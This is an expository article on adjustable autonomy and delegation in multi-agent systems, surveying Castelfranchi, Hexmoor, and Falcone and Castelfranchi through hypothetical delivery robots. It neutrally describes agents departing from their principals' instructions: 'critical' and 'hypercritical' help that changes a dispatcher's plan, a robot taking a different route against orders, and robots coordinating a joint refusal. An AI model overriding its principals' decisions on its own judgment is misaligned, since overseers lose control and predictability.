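# Adjustable autonomy and trust in multi-agent systems

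## Autonomy as a relation between agents

Adjustable autonomy allows an agent's share of the decisions to grow or shrink while it works. The agent itself, another agent or a person may make the change. An agent here is any program, robot or person that perceives its surroundings and acts to achieve goals, and a multi-agent system is a set of agents whose actions affect one another. Most research on adjustable autonomy comes from artificial intelligence and robotics, where designers want machines that can work unattended but still let someone step in.

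A convenient starting date for research on adjustable autonomy is 22–24 March 1999, when the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium on the subject at Stanford University. The call for papers defined the term as "dynamically adjusting the level of autonomy of an agent depending on the situation". Falcone and Castelfranchi quoted that definition at the symposium in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, and proposed a theory of delegation to specify the levels of autonomy that the definition presupposes.

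Many agents in this literature follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design. Huber explains its parts in *Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures*, another symposium paper. Beliefs are the agent's picture of the current state of the world, desires are its goals, and an intention is a commitment to a particular plan for reaching a goal. Huber adds capabilities, the basic functions and ready-made plans available to the agent. The design suits the study of autonomy because it shows where an outside influence has entered. Somebody may have given the agent a false belief or a goal, or replaced its plan.

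In a hypothetical delivery service, a human dispatcher works with two wheeled robots, A and B, that carry parcels across a town. Each robot can act alone, ask the dispatcher, or give help to and receive help from the other robot. Robot B believes that the bridge is open, has the goal of getting a parcel to the pharmacy by noon, and intends to take the bridge.

### From whom, and about what

B can be called autonomous or not, depending on which other party and which decision we consider. The dispatcher chose the parcel and the deadline, and B chose the bridge, which has a gate that only A can open. B is autonomous from the dispatcher about the route but not about which parcel to carry, and it is not autonomous from A about getting through the gate.

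Carabelea, Boissier and Florea (2004), in *Autonomy in Multi-agent Systems*, classified the forms of autonomy in the literature and drew a general definition from them: an agent X is autonomous from Y, about some matter p, in a context C, if Y does not impose X's behaviour on that matter in that context. Nowostawski and Purvis (2007), in *The Concept of Autonomy in Distributed Computation and Multi-agent Systems*, find this definition useful but object that "context" and "imposed" have no precise meaning. Their objection to "imposed" is reasonable. If the dispatcher tells B that the bridge is closed, B will change its route without having received an order, and it is unclear whether the dispatcher imposed the change.

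Research on human-robot interaction usually treats autonomy as independence from a human operator. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* gives the field's predominant definition as the degree to which a robot operates without continuous supervision or intervention from a human operator, and calls this definition relatively narrow. Under that definition, B would count as highly autonomous on a day when the dispatcher never looked at the screen, even if A directed B's every turn.

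Huber discusses two proposals that define autonomy without reference to a second party. Covrigaru and Lindsay counted features such as self-initiated activity, adaptability and robustness, while Luck and d'Inverno asked whether the agent has motivations, meaning desires or preferences that can lead it to adopt goals. Huber objects that an agent could pass either test even if an outside force dictated all of its goals. The objection is less damaging to Luck and d'Inverno, who imply that motivations arise inside the agent, though Huber notes that they do not require it. It still shows that a list of the agent's own qualities does not capture whether others control the agent, since two identical copies of B would get the same score even if one took orders all day and the other took none.

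### Dependence

The relational view owes most to the Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi (1995) claimed that autonomy is a relational concept, and in *Founding Agents Autonomy on Dependence Theory*, Castelfranchi (2000) tied it to dependence. Frasheri, Cürüklü and Ekström restate the account in *Analysis of Perceived Helpfulness in Adaptive Autonomous Agent Populations* and base the behaviour of their simulated software agents on it. In this account, an agent may lack a means to perform a task, whether an ability, a piece of knowledge or an external resource. If it relies on a second agent for that means, it is not autonomous from the second agent with respect to that task.

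To apply the account to B, one lists what it takes to reach the pharmacy (a charged battery, a map, the gate code), strikes out what B already has, and asks who could supply the rest. If only the code is missing and only A knows it, B depends on A for this delivery, but on nobody for a delivery on the near side of the river. Whom B depends on can change within the hour. Frasheri and colleagues describe an agent that can do a task at one moment but cannot continue alone later because its battery has run down.

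The dispatcher, who cannot be on both banks of the river at once, also depends on the robots. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish weak dependence, where the person could do the job but prefers to delegate it, from strong dependence, where the person lacks the local knowledge, expertise, reaction speed or physical skill to do it. They expected software agents to matter mainly in cases of strong dependence. By Castelfranchi's account, a dispatcher who strongly depends on B to know what is happening at the bridge is not autonomous from B with respect to the delivery, even if B formally reports to the dispatcher.

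One difficulty is deciding how much an agent must lack before it loses autonomy from another. In the simulations of Frasheri and colleagues, an agent that gets no answer to its request for help tries the task anyway, with a lower chance of success. They borrow Johnson and colleagues' distinction between hard interdependence, where the task fails without help, and soft interdependence, where help only improves the result. If A's help would save B ten minutes, B still has autonomy from A on a strict reading of "lacks any means", since B can reach the pharmacy without A. But if the task includes the noon deadline, B may be unable to complete it without A's help. Two observers who agree on every fact can therefore disagree about B's autonomy because they state the goal differently.

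Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, hold that acting within a group or organisation limits an agent's autonomy but may also provide powers and resources that increase it. For example, if the dispatcher also learns the gate code, B still needs help but can ask either A or the dispatcher, so A can no longer hold up the delivery by refusing.

All of this concerns social autonomy, or autonomy from other agents. Castelfranchi distinguished it from autonomy from the environment, which he called stimulus autonomy. This depends on whether outside events trigger an agent's behaviour directly or through its own beliefs and goals. A robot that interprets a flash of light as a shop sign and drives on has more stimulus autonomy than one that brakes at every flash. This difference does not determine either robot's obligations to the dispatcher.

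Nowostawski and Purvis doubt that autonomy from other agents can be separated from autonomy from the environment. In their model, an agent's environment is everything it takes in, including messages from users, signals from other agents, stored data and norms (rules of conduct that a group expects its members to follow). An agent is then a function from that input to an output, and "autonomy from the environment" makes no sense. They grant that dividing up the environment may still be useful for studying interactions with users or other agents. Adjustable autonomy needs this division, because B can ask the dispatcher for permission, bargain with A or refuse them both, but can't do any of this with a flooded street.

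### Able to act and allowed to decide

In ordinary talk about autonomous machines, people conflate what a machine can do, which the literature calls self-sufficiency, with what it may decide, which the literature calls self-directedness. *Autonomy Reconsidered*, by Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, quotes Bradshaw and colleagues, who define self-sufficiency as "the capability of an entity to take care of itself" and self-directedness as "freedom from outside control".

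Self-sufficiency and self-directedness can easily occur separately. Suppose B has good cameras, a full battery and a record of a thousand safe road crossings, but the dispatcher has ordered it to stop at every kerb and wait for approval. B is self-sufficient at crossing roads but has no self-directedness about when to cross. The order delays B and keeps interrupting the dispatcher, who could solve both problems by sending one message to lift it.

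Now suppose that A may cross anywhere, but its camera is useless after dark. A is fully self-directed but not self-sufficient at night. More permission would not help and might do harm, because A would keep making a decision it cannot make well. A needs a new camera, or B in front of it. Saying that both robots "lack full autonomy" would be correct but would not identify which one needs repair.

Dependence theory can cover both cases if permission counts as one of the means an agent may lack. A depends on somebody for sight, and B depends on the dispatcher for permission to cross. Castelfranchi and Falcone move toward this view by listing norms among the things that provide or limit an agent's external resources. But the two kinds of lack differ, because B is physically able to cross without permission and could do so through a fault or a badly stated goal, while no fault would enable A to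 see in the dark.

Authors also differ on how much freedom self-directedness requires. Frasheri and colleagues require an agent to be able to choose its own goals, which a delivery robot with a dispatcher is unlikely to be able to do. Falcone and Castelfranchi allow for less freedom. On their scale, an agent may have discretion only over how it carries out a plan that somebody else has fixed, over the choice of plan, or over the goals themselves. B usually has a good deal of freedom by this measure, since the dispatcher names the pharmacy and leaves the rest to B.

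### Who makes the change

Goodrich and colleagues illustrate fixed automation with a toaster that runs for the same time whatever bread is in it, even if the bread burns. A toaster that sensed how brown the bread was would be closer to autonomy, because it would respond to changes in its surroundings. Neither toaster has adjustable autonomy, because who makes the decisions never changes. Another of their examples, a clothes dryer, comes closer. It sets the heat from a moisture sensor, but its owner can take that decision away from the machine by forcing it to a constant temperature, and later give it back.

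Writers use the remaining terms inconsistently. Frasheri and colleagues report that some authors reserve "adjustable autonomy" for systems in which the human decides how autonomous the agent is, while others use it for any way of sharing such decisions between human and agent. The broad use is more practical because it leaves "adaptive autonomy" free for cases where the agent itself makes the change. If the dispatcher orders B to ask before every crossing, B's autonomy is adjustable but not adaptive. It is both if B detects that fog has obscured its cameras and hands the crossing over to the dispatcher without being asked. An aircraft's autopilot does something similar when it disengages because it can no longer guarantee the glide path.

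In mixed-initiative interaction, either side may take the lead. The dispatcher can take over a decision, and B can offer one or ask for one, as needed. "Sliding autonomy," as Frasheri and colleagues describe it, is narrower. The system switches between full autonomy and remote control task by task, so the dispatcher might steer B through the market remotely and let it drive itself on the open road.

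In practice, it matters who can change an agent's autonomy. Frasheri and colleagues cite a simulated search-and-rescue mission in which other researchers let only the agents change their autonomy, only the human change it, or both. The most victims were identified when both could. One simulated mission is thin support for a general rule, but the result is plausible because the human and the agents have different information. B has to tell the dispatcher that its camera has fogged over, and the dispatcher has to tell B that the police have just closed the bridge.

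### The isolated agent

If autonomy is always autonomy from somebody, an agent with nobody around it seems to have as much autonomy as possible. Suppose B is stuck in a tunnel with a flat battery. While the dispatcher is on duty and could bring a fresh one, B depends on the dispatcher and is not autonomous from the dispatcher with respect to getting out. Then the dispatcher goes home and A breaks down, leaving nobody who could help. B now depends on nobody, so the relational account implies that it has become more autonomous by losing any chance of rescue, which looks absurd.

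Huber's own measure has the same problem. He counts the layers of reasoning and representation between outside influences and an agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and capabilities. More layers mean more autonomy, up to a maximum of infinity, where no outside influence can get in. Huber equates this with what Huhns and Singh call absolute autonomy, in which an agent completely ignores all others, and says such an agent would probably be "completely sociopathic".

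The usual way out is to distinguish relative from absolute autonomy. Nowostawski and Purvis give the distinction a formal shape. Let E be the set of data sources that an agent X reads in some context. Another agent Y controls X in that context if Y can write to every source in E. With the formulas slightly simplified, the two kinds of autonomy are then:

Relative autonomy: for every agent Y, there is a source D in E that Y cannot write to.

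Absolute autonomy: there is a source D in E that no agent Y can write to.

The two definitions differ only in the order of "every agent" and "a source", but they are not equivalent. Suppose B reads only destinations from the dispatcher and map updates from A. Neither supplies all of B's input, so B is relatively autonomous. It is not absolutely autonomous, because all of its input comes from the two of them. If B also had a camera pointed at the weather, which nobody controls, it would be absolutely autonomous as well.

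The definition is easy to satisfy, since one uncontrolled source is enough. A robot with an unbreakable rule to obey the dispatcher would count as autonomous from the dispatcher as long as it also read its own thermometer, even if the reading never affected anything it did. The formulas by themselves also don't rule out autonomy for the robot in the tunnel. With no other agents around, B automatically satisfies the condition for relative autonomy, and it satisfies the other condition if it has at least one working sensor.

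The distinction separates two questions that the objection treats as one. A claim of relative autonomy is about who can impose what on whom, so it is empty when no other agent is present, and it is not praise for the agent. Nowostawski and Purvis argue further that absolute autonomy makes no sense as a property of real computational agents, though it is useful to assume it of the agents one deals with. They infer from their experiments that any closed collection of agents would be limited in its ability to learn and adapt, because the evolving programs in them needed a constant flow of outside information to keep growing in complexity. That is a large generalization from evolving programs, but the experiments do count against treating isolation as an ideal.

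Something still has to express what is wrong with B in the tunnel, and for that one needs a measure of the agent's own powers. The word "absolute" has been stretched to cover this as well. For *Autonomy*, a chapter on variable and generative forms of autonomy, the absolute notion is the ability to generate one's own goals, which B may well keep for as long as its memory has power. Goodrich and colleagues offer a more telling measure under the heading of absolute autonomy. They take all the courses of events that a robot's algorithm can produce within a time limit, and ask what fraction of them pass through a goal state:

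fulfilment = (size of the set of successful courses) / (size of the set of all possible courses)

A fulfilment of one means the robot always succeeds without help. B's fulfilment in the tunnel is zero, whether or not a dispatcher is on duty.

A thermostat whose only goal is to keep a room at or below a set temperature also scores one on this measure, given a strong enough air conditioner and enough time, although it can do almost nothing. Goodrich and colleagues accept this result because they call the thermostat autonomous only in the sense that it needs no human input, not in the sense that it is capable of much interesting behaviour. In their simulation of a robot crossing a grid, the robot had low fulfilment when it moved in the intended direction 40 per cent of the time and had a time limit of 40. It had high fulfilment when those figures were 90 per cent and 60 and its planning gave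 more weight to distant rewards. Because all three settings changed at once, the comparison does not show how much each contributed, and one of them, the time limit, belongs to the task rather than the robot. Although this absolute kind of autonomy leaves out the other party, it is still defined relative to a goal.

When the dispatcher returns in the morning with a charged battery, B is more likely to reach the pharmacy. By Castelfranchi's account, it also becomes dependent again. Both can be true, and a dispatcher deciding how much to leave to B that day would want to know both.

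## How an agent works out its own autonomy

A delivery robot has to choose repeatedly whether to carry on alone, ask somebody or pass the job on. Henry Hexmoor, a computer scientist at the University of North Dakota and later the University of Arkansas, built an account of autonomy around that choice in papers published from 1999 to 2002. Like Castelfranchi, he treats autonomy as a relation between agents, and Goodrich and colleagues quote his description of it as "a social notion".

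### A stance towards a goal

Hexmoor (2001), in *Situated Autonomy*, limits the idea to an agent's choice of action from moment to moment and leaves aside autonomy as a lasting trait. Situated autonomy is a mapping, meaning a rule that takes certain inputs and returns an output:

(agent, situation, goal) → stance towards the goal

The agent then uses the stance to generate the most appropriate action. A change in any input can change the stance. Robot A might deliver a parcel of medicine alone when its battery is full but look for help with the same parcel when its battery is low. Robot B, with an equally low battery, might carry on because it knows a shortcut. Robot A might also give up on delivering a box of leaflets in conditions where it would keep trying to deliver the medicine.

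An agent can abandon the goal, adopt it as entirely its own, delegate it to another agent, or collaborate with others and bear some responsibility. Hexmoor also lists partial responsibility as a separate stance. This overlaps with collaboration, but it could also describe a robot that works alone and is willing to try the pharmacy's door once but not to come back later.

Hexmoor defines responsibility as the amount of effort an agent is willing to spend on seeing that the goal is achieved, so A keeps some responsibility for a parcel it has given to B if it is willing to check that the parcel arrived. This differs from ordinary usage, in which a person can be responsible for a job and make no effort to do it. If the dispatcher assigns a parcel to B and B is unwilling to move, B has no responsibility for it in Hexmoor's sense, though the dispatcher would blame B for the delay.

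The stance describes an agent's autonomy only coarsely. A degree of autonomy adds detail, which is useful because one stance covers many arrangements. For example, agent A could share a delivery with agent B by asking B's opinion of the route, or by letting B carry the parcel nine-tenths of the way. Hexmoor (2001) derives this degree in *A Cognitive Model of Situated Autonomy*, after discussing the mental ingredients that go into it.

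Giving the goal away is a case of adaptive autonomy because A makes that choice itself, even though it then has less say over how the parcel travels. If the dispatcher had ordered the same handover, A would have moved in exactly the same way, but this would not be adaptive autonomy because A would not have worked out its own stance.

### Robot A at a blocked road

Hexmoor's *Stages of autonomy determination* (2001) divides the reasoning into stages. The paper is about software agents that manage knowledge in organisations alongside other software agents and human workers, and it sketches a case study to motivate the reasoning. The stages can also be applied to the delivery service. The numbers below and the details of how A carries out each stage are invented for illustration.

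At half past eleven, A is taking a parcel to a clinic that needs it by noon, and a fallen tree blocks the road.

A begins by recognising which autonomies are possible, given its beliefs, desires and intentions. It believes that a muddy footpath leads round the tree, that the dispatcher is on duty, and that B is on the far side of the tree with room for a parcel. It still wants the parcel to arrive by noon, but its intention to follow the road no longer serves that desire. A can therefore try the footpath alone, ask the dispatcher to find a route and guide it, share the job by passing the parcel to B over the trunk, or give up. These options depend on A's beliefs rather than on the facts, so A could not consider sharing the job with B if it did not know that B was nearby.

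Next, A chooses among the options using decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose arriving by noon is worth 10 units and arriving late is worth nothing. For each option, A multiplies 10 by the chance of arriving on time, then subtracts the value of the battery power and other agents' time it would use.

| Option | Chance of arriving by noon | Cost | Expected utility |
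|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Ask the dispatcher | 0.8 | 3 | 5 |
| Share the job with B | 0.9 | 2 | 7 |
| Abandon the delivery | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sharing the job with B comes out best, so A sends B a message.

In the third stage, an agent revises its choice to account for another agent's autonomy. A had assumed that B could accept the parcel on its own authority, but B replies that it needs the dispatcher's permission to leave its route. Sharing now takes up the dispatcher's time as well as B's, which raises the cost from 2 to 5, and the wait for permission lowers the chance of success to 0.8. The expected utility of sharing falls to 3, so A chooses to ask the dispatcher for a route instead, which has an expected utility of 5. A's battery, map and goal are the same as before, and its choice changes only because B has less autonomy than A had believed.

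Hexmoor adds that agents might also experience new, derived autonomies. A natural reading is that an agent can gain autonomy when another agent's autonomy changes. Suppose the dispatcher answers A by lifting the restriction on B for the rest of the day. B gains autonomy directly because it can now choose its own route. A also gains autonomy, although nobody has given it a new permission or ability, because B can now help it get the parcel past the tree without the dispatcher's help. In the terms of dependence theory, A depends less on the dispatcher because it has a second possible helper.

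The weak point in this procedure is A's estimate of its own chances. While the restriction on B is in force, asking the dispatcher is worth 5 and the footpath is worth 4. A would choose the footpath if it estimated its chance of success there at above 0.6 instead of at 0.5. A slightly overconfident robot would therefore take the muddy footpath instead of asking, even if its arithmetic was correct.

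Hexmoor's *Autonomy in Spacecraft Software Architecture* (1999) already included self-knowledge in its definition of autonomy. It defines a system as autonomous to the extent that it can be aware of its performance and improve on its pre-programmed ability to deal with its surroundings, or can alter the way it represents the world. By this definition, a car with cruise control is only a "device", and a chess program can be intelligent without being autonomous. The paper also proposes measuring how well a system notices its own faults by dividing the time between a fault's start and its detection by the system's total operating time. If A's camera cracks at nine and A notices at ten, in an eight-hour shift, the ratio is 1/8, and A would overrate its ability to act alone for that hour.

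### When each agent reacts to the other

In the example, A revises its choice once and B's position stays fixed. If B also revises its choice in response to A's, the revisions may never end.

Suppose a branch lies across a lane that robots A and B both want to use, and either can drag it aside. A clear lane is worth 10 to each robot, minus 4 for any robot that drags the branch. If B drags the branch, A gets 6 by helping and 10 by leaving it to B. If B doesn't, A gets 6 by dragging it and nothing otherwise. Each robot therefore does best by doing the opposite of the other. If both plan to drag the branch and then revise their plans at the same moment, both decide to leave it. When they revise again, both decide to drag it, and they can keep switching like this indefinitely.

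Taking turns solves the problem in this case. If A revises its plan first, it leaves the branch to B, and B then has no reason to change its own. The result depends on the order, because whichever robot revises first avoids the work.

Agents that take turns changing their autonomy may still never settle if they want incompatible things. Suppose robots A and B can each consult the other about routes or decide alone. A wants to consult B only when B is deciding alone, because B's opinion is then independent. B wants to save radio power, so it keeps its channel open only when A is consulting. If both start out deciding alone, A switches to consulting and B follows. A then has nothing to learn from B and goes back to deciding alone, and B does the same. Each change suits the robot that makes it, but after four changes both are deciding alone again and the cycle repeats.

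Game theory offers a partial solution. If each robot gains one unit when it gets the arrangement it wants and nothing otherwise, and each tosses a fair coin to decide whether to consult, neither can do better on average by changing its odds. But two robots that react to each other's latest choice will not necessarily reach this equilibrium. A dispatcher may also dislike a robot that asks for advice at random.

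The process is guaranteed to settle under stronger conditions. Suppose both robots are trying to raise the same total, such as the value of all deliveries minus all costs, and they change stances one at a time, only when the change raises that total. If each robot can abandon a goal, keep it, give it away or share it, there are sixteen combinations of stances. No combination can recur, because every change raises the total, so the robots must stop after at most fifteen changes.

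The robots may still settle on a poor combination of stances. Suppose the total is 8 when each robot works alone, 14 when both go to the bridge and swap parcels, and 5 when only one goes to the bridge. If both are working alone, a change of stance by just one of them would lower the total to 5, so they stay at 8 unless they change together to reach 14.

A designer can stop the revisions by limiting their number or by making each robot commit to its latest choice for ten minutes. In the consulting example, the outcome would then depend on when the revisions stopped. Cheng, Micacchi and Cohen, in *Adjusting the Autonomy of Collections of Agents in Multiagent Systems*, pointed out that researchers had designed agents that could reason about when to transfer control of a decision and to whom, but lacked a method for integrating these individual adjustments. The branch and bridge examples show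 why such a method matters even when each agent reasons well for itself.

### Groups and power

Hexmoor also discusses the conditions under which a group of agents might hold a collective attitude about its autonomy towards agents outside it. He considers group attitudes a new concept and a strong basis for theories of dynamic organisational structure, in which relations between members change while the organisation is working.

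A group can be autonomous from an outsider even when none of its members is. Suppose robot A knows the code for the bridge gate and robot B has the only good map of the far bank. Alone, each would need the dispatcher to supply what it lacks. Together they can deliver to the far bank without the dispatcher, and might adopt the attitude that they will settle far-bank deliveries between themselves. A group can also be less autonomous than its members. Either robot could recharge at a public kiosk during normal hours, but both can do so on the same day only if the owner stays late, so the pair depends on the owner for something that neither would need alone. Averaging the members' autonomy therefore doesn't give the group's autonomy.

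A collective attitude requires more than agreement. A and B might each prefer not to involve the dispatcher. If B started sending the dispatcher all its questions about the far bank, only B's attitude would have changed, whereas if the attitude belonged to the pair, B would have broken a commitment that A relied on when planning its day. This also suggests how a group attitude could change an organisation. While A and B hold theirs, the dispatcher acts less like a supervisor for the far bank and more like a customer who gives an address and waits. Once B's map goes out of date, the pair may need supervision again.

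Hexmoor (2002) went further into group effects in *A model of absolute autonomy and power*. He uses "absolute" autonomy to mean an agent's liberty over its preferences, whereas Nowostawski and Purvis use it to mean having a data source that no other agent controls. His model describes an affinity between autonomy and power. Hexmoor argues that agents with similar individual levels of both experience an adjusted level of each because they are in a group of like agents. He illustrates the model with task allocation, which is deciding which agent does which job.

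An agent can have autonomy without power in these senses, or the reverse, much as it can be self-directed without being self-sufficient, or the reverse. Still, autonomy and power are plausibly related, since a robot that can do many jobs has more opportunities to prefer one to another, and a robot that is allowed to refuse jobs can save its battery for those it does well.

Being one of several similar robots could raise or lower either level. If A refuses an unpleasant parcel, the dispatcher can give it to B, so A's refusal has less force than it would if A were the only robot. But if A and B can coordinate a joint refusal and the dispatcher has no other helpers, the dispatcher may have to bargain with them.

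### Rank, and who sets it

Before he wrote about stances, Hexmoor and his colleagues Lafary and Trosen argued that an agent's level of autonomy corresponds closely to its rank, and that an autonomous agent makes decisions differently when it considers its rank relative to other agents. Hexmoor's paper on spacecraft refers to five ranks but lists six. From least to most autonomous, they are remote control, instructible, underling, cooperative, boss and fully autonomous.

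A rank lasts longer than a stance and can limit which stances are available. A might be both an underling to the dispatcher and a boss to B. It could then order B to adopt a delivery as its goal, but could only ask the dispatcher for help. The order of the ranks is less convincing as a scale of autonomy. A boss that cannot do the work itself depends heavily on its underlings, perhaps more than one cooperative robot depends on another. "Fully autonomous" also fits awkwardly in a list of ranks relative to other agents, because it could describe an agent with nobody above or below it.

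For spacecraft, Hexmoor did not think the agent needed to reflect on its own level at all. Where a human user has ultimate control, the user changes the level and gives new instructions. The agent must instead be interruptible. The user needs to be able to suppress a behaviour, which means stopping it while it is under way, or to supersede it by putting another in its place. His example is a robot arm that pushes widgets off a conveyor belt into a bucket. When a person replaces a full bucket, the new one may stand in a slightly different spot. A slow robot pushes widgets onto the floor, and somebody has to clean them up, but a robot that keeps checking the bucket's position also incurs a cost. He proposed to compare the two costs with an interruption metric:

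(L − O) / N

L is the cost of responding slowly to interruptions, O is the overhead of responding quickly, and N is the normal cost of running the system. Suppose slow responses to the dispatcher's messages cost B 6 units a day in wrong turns, checking the radio more often would cost 2, and B's normal running cost is 20. The metric is 0.2, which is positive, so the extra checking is worthwhile.

Giving the user control removes the danger that A will overrate itself and choose the footpath, but the dispatcher still relies on A to report the fallen tree. Interruptibility lets the dispatcher's decision take effect quickly, but it doesn't help the dispatcher know when to make one.

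A system's developers can also set limits before the user or the agent makes any choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that greater capability need not bring greater autonomy, and that developers can decide how much autonomy an agent with given capabilities should have. A's manufacturer could, for instance, rule out unpaved paths unless a person approves them. A could then not take the footpath alone, even with a 0.9 chance of success, but it could still use Hexmoor's stages to choose between asking the dispatcher, sharing the job with B and giving up.

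## Delegation and help

Falcone and Castelfranchi base their theory of adjustable autonomy on the terms of delegation. In their account, an agent's autonomy changes when the delegator changes what it hands over or when the delegatee changes how it takes on the task. For example, if robot A hands a parcel across a fallen tree to robot B, the two must settle whether B will follow a particular street or only get the parcel to the clinic, and whether B may change the plan on the way.

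They define delegation very broadly. One agent delegates to another when it needs or likes something the other does and includes that action in its own plan. The helper's side of this is adoption, which means taking on a goal because another agent has it and keeping it only as long as that agent does. If B is bringing A a fresh battery so that A can reach the clinic, and the dispatcher cancels A's trip, B no longer has a reason to deliver the battery.

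### With and without agreement

Delegation in this broad sense can exist in the delegator's mind alone. Suppose a branch blocks a lane and B sees A driving up to it. B wants the lane clear, believes that A can and will drag the branch aside in time, and would rather A did it. These beliefs and preferences give B grounds for relying on A, and Falcone and Castelfranchi equate them with trust. B decides to rely on A when it includes A's action in its own plan and drops any intention of its own to move the branch.

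In what Falcone and Castelfranchi call weak delegation, agent B exploits something that agent A was going to do anyway. B makes no request and exerts no influence, and A doesn't know that B is relying on it. The delegatee doesn't even need a mind, since B could rely on an automatic door in much the same way.

In strict delegation, the delegatee knows that the delegator is relying on it and accepts the task. B asks A to move the branch, and A agrees. Both now believe that B wants the lane clear, that A can and will clear it, and that A has committed to B to do so. Each also believes that the other believes these things. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this relation a contract.

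A may make exactly the same movements under weak delegation as after an agreement, but its autonomy from B differs. Under weak delegation, A can turn round and leave the branch where it is without breaking a commitment, although B's plan then fails. It would break one if it did this after an agreement. Weak delegation takes B no effort to set up, but it gives B no claim on A and no right to a warning.

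These definitions don't cover the case where B drags the branch into A's path so that A has to move it. B is doing more than exploiting A's plans, but A has not agreed to anything. This kind of influence may restrict A more than an open request would, because A has no chance to refuse.

### How much the task leaves open

Falcone and Castelfranchi treat a task as an action paired with its intended result. Delegating an action also delegates some result of it, and delegating only a result also delegates at least one action that produces it, though the delegator may not know which.

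In closed delegation, the delegator specifies the task completely, and the delegatee only has to execute it. For example, the dispatcher might tell B to go up Mill Lane, turn left at the bank, cross at the lights and ring the second bell. In open delegation, the dispatcher might say only that the parcel must reach the pharmacy by noon. B then has to find a plan, and may have to choose between several, so the dispatcher is delegating those decisions as well as the delivery. Many instructions fall between these extremes, such as telling B to use the bridge without saying how to get there.

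A delegator can also let B decide whether and when to act. If the dispatcher tells B to "recharge if the battery falls below 20 per cent", B checks the battery, but the dispatcher has set the condition. If the dispatcher says "recharge if you need to", B also decides what counts as needing to.

Falcone and Castelfranchi stress that delegators use open delegation because they often don't know enough to specify the task, not just to save effort. The dispatcher cannot list every turn to the pharmacy without knowing which streets will have roadworks at eleven. They add that an autonomous agent always has some latitude, because it must at least monitor and adapt its own movements, as B does even on the Mill Lane route when it has to steer round a pushchair.

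If the dispatcher gives A and B each part of a delivery and lets them decide how to do it, there may be nobody who knows the whole plan. The dispatcher knows the address and the deadline, A knows how it will reach the bridge, and B knows how it will get from the bridge to the door. The agent with the relevant knowledge makes each decision, but A can disrupt B's part without realising it.

Someone may also have to check the result. The dispatcher can do this personally, leave it to B, ask A to do it, or skip the check. Falcone and Castelfranchi hold that a delegatee's autonomy from the delegator grows with the openness of the task, the number of decisions it involves, and the number of checks the delegator drops or leaves to the delegatee. B therefore gains little autonomy if the dispatcher asks A to inspect B's deliveries instead of doing so personally.

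### Levels of help

A delegatee can respond to the same request in several ways. Suppose the dispatcher asks B to carry a box of vaccines along Market Street to the clinic, and plans to send the syringes later. The table below lists the levels of help that Falcone and Castelfranchi name. They mention sub-help without defining it, so its definition comes from *Effects of Robot's Adaptive Autonomy on Users Experience in a Museum Scenario* (Cantucci, Marini and Falcone, 2024).

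| Level | What the delegatee does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-help | Fails to complete the task but achieves a sub-goal | B gets the box only as far as a refrigerated locker near the clinic |
| Literal help | Does exactly what the delegator asked | B takes the box along Market Street to the clinic |
| Overhelp | Does more than the delegator asked, without changing the delegator's plan | B takes the box along Market Street and brings the syringes too |
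| Critical help | Achieves the result but changes the action or plan | B finds Market Street blocked and takes the river road |
| Critical overhelp | Does more than the delegator asked and also changes the action or plan | B takes the river road and brings the syringes too |
| Hypercritical help | Serves a goal or interest that the delegator overlooked, without doing the action or fully achieving the result | B learns that the clinic's refrigerator has failed and returns the box to the depot before the vaccines spoil |

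The levels cannot be ranked simply from less to more help, because overhelp extends what the delegator gets, while critical help changes how the delegator gets it. Hypercritical help might leave the dispatcher with nothing they asked for.

A higher level does not guarantee a better outcome either. B's extra syringes are a nuisance if A has already delivered some. In *The Influence of Robot Autonomy on Sense of Control and Trust*, Woźniak, De Tommaso and colleagues classify a robot's decisions by whether the outcome is better than, equal to or worse than what the person requested. Critical help could fall into any of these classes, because B can choose the river road for good reasons and still get stuck there.

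The delegatee can go beyond literal help only if it knows what the request is for. B cannot bring the syringes unless it knows about the vaccination session, or return the vaccines unless it knows that they must stay cold. Falcone and Castelfranchi accept that an agent able to reason about the delegator's wider interests is more useful, but also slower to obey and more likely to do something the delegator did not expect.

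### Changing the terms

The delegatee can also adjust its own autonomy through the level of help it gives. If B accepts a closed task and then gives critical help, it makes a decision that the dispatcher meant to keep. In *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent*, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001) call adjustment bilateral because either party can make it, and bidirectional because it can raise or lower the delegatee's autonomy.

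On the delegator's side, they trace adjustment to a crisis of trust. The delegatee adjusts its autonomy when it disagrees with the amount of trust it has received, because it has more or less confidence in itself or in the circumstances than the delegator does. With the reasons that their earlier paper gives for open delegation and for helping beyond a request, the possibilities look like this:

| Who makes the change | Reasons to raise the delegatee's autonomy | Reasons to lower it |
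|---|---|---|
| Delegator | It lacks the local knowledge, skill or speed to specify the task, or has come to trust the delegatee more | It has lost trust in the delegatee's ability to do some part of the task |
| Delegatee | It has more confidence in itself or the circumstances than the delegator has, or sees that the requested action is impossible, useless, harmful to another goal or worse than an alternative | It has less confidence than the delegator has, or lacks the competence, knowledge or conditions for the task |

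The delegatee's reasons for lowering its own autonomy are easy to overlook. Suppose the dispatcher tells B to pick its own way across the icy square, remembering how well B did last winter. B knows that its tyres have worn smooth since then, so it asks the dispatcher to steer. The dispatcher's trust was reasonable given what the dispatcher knew, but B had better information about its tyres.

Adjustment also has several dimensions. After B delivers a parcel to the wrong house, the dispatcher might still let it choose its routes but require a photograph of every door. If the dispatcher also lets B choose more of its routes that day, B gains autonomy over routes and loses some over checking, and no single number describes the change well.

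Falcone and Castelfranchi add a dimension they call meta-autonomy, the freedom to start or reopen negotiations about the task. B might have to follow Market Street exactly but still be free to call the dispatcher and propose the river road. Another robot might be free to choose any street but unable to question the deadline. A delegator who is wary of surprises concedes less by letting the robot propose changes than by letting it make them.

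### When a helpful robot changes the route

Suppose the dispatcher tells A to take the vaccines along Market Street. A learns from a traffic feed that market stalls have blocked the street, and takes the river road instead. The dispatcher objects. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this a collaborative conflict, because it arises from the delegatee's wish to help the delegator better than the request allows.

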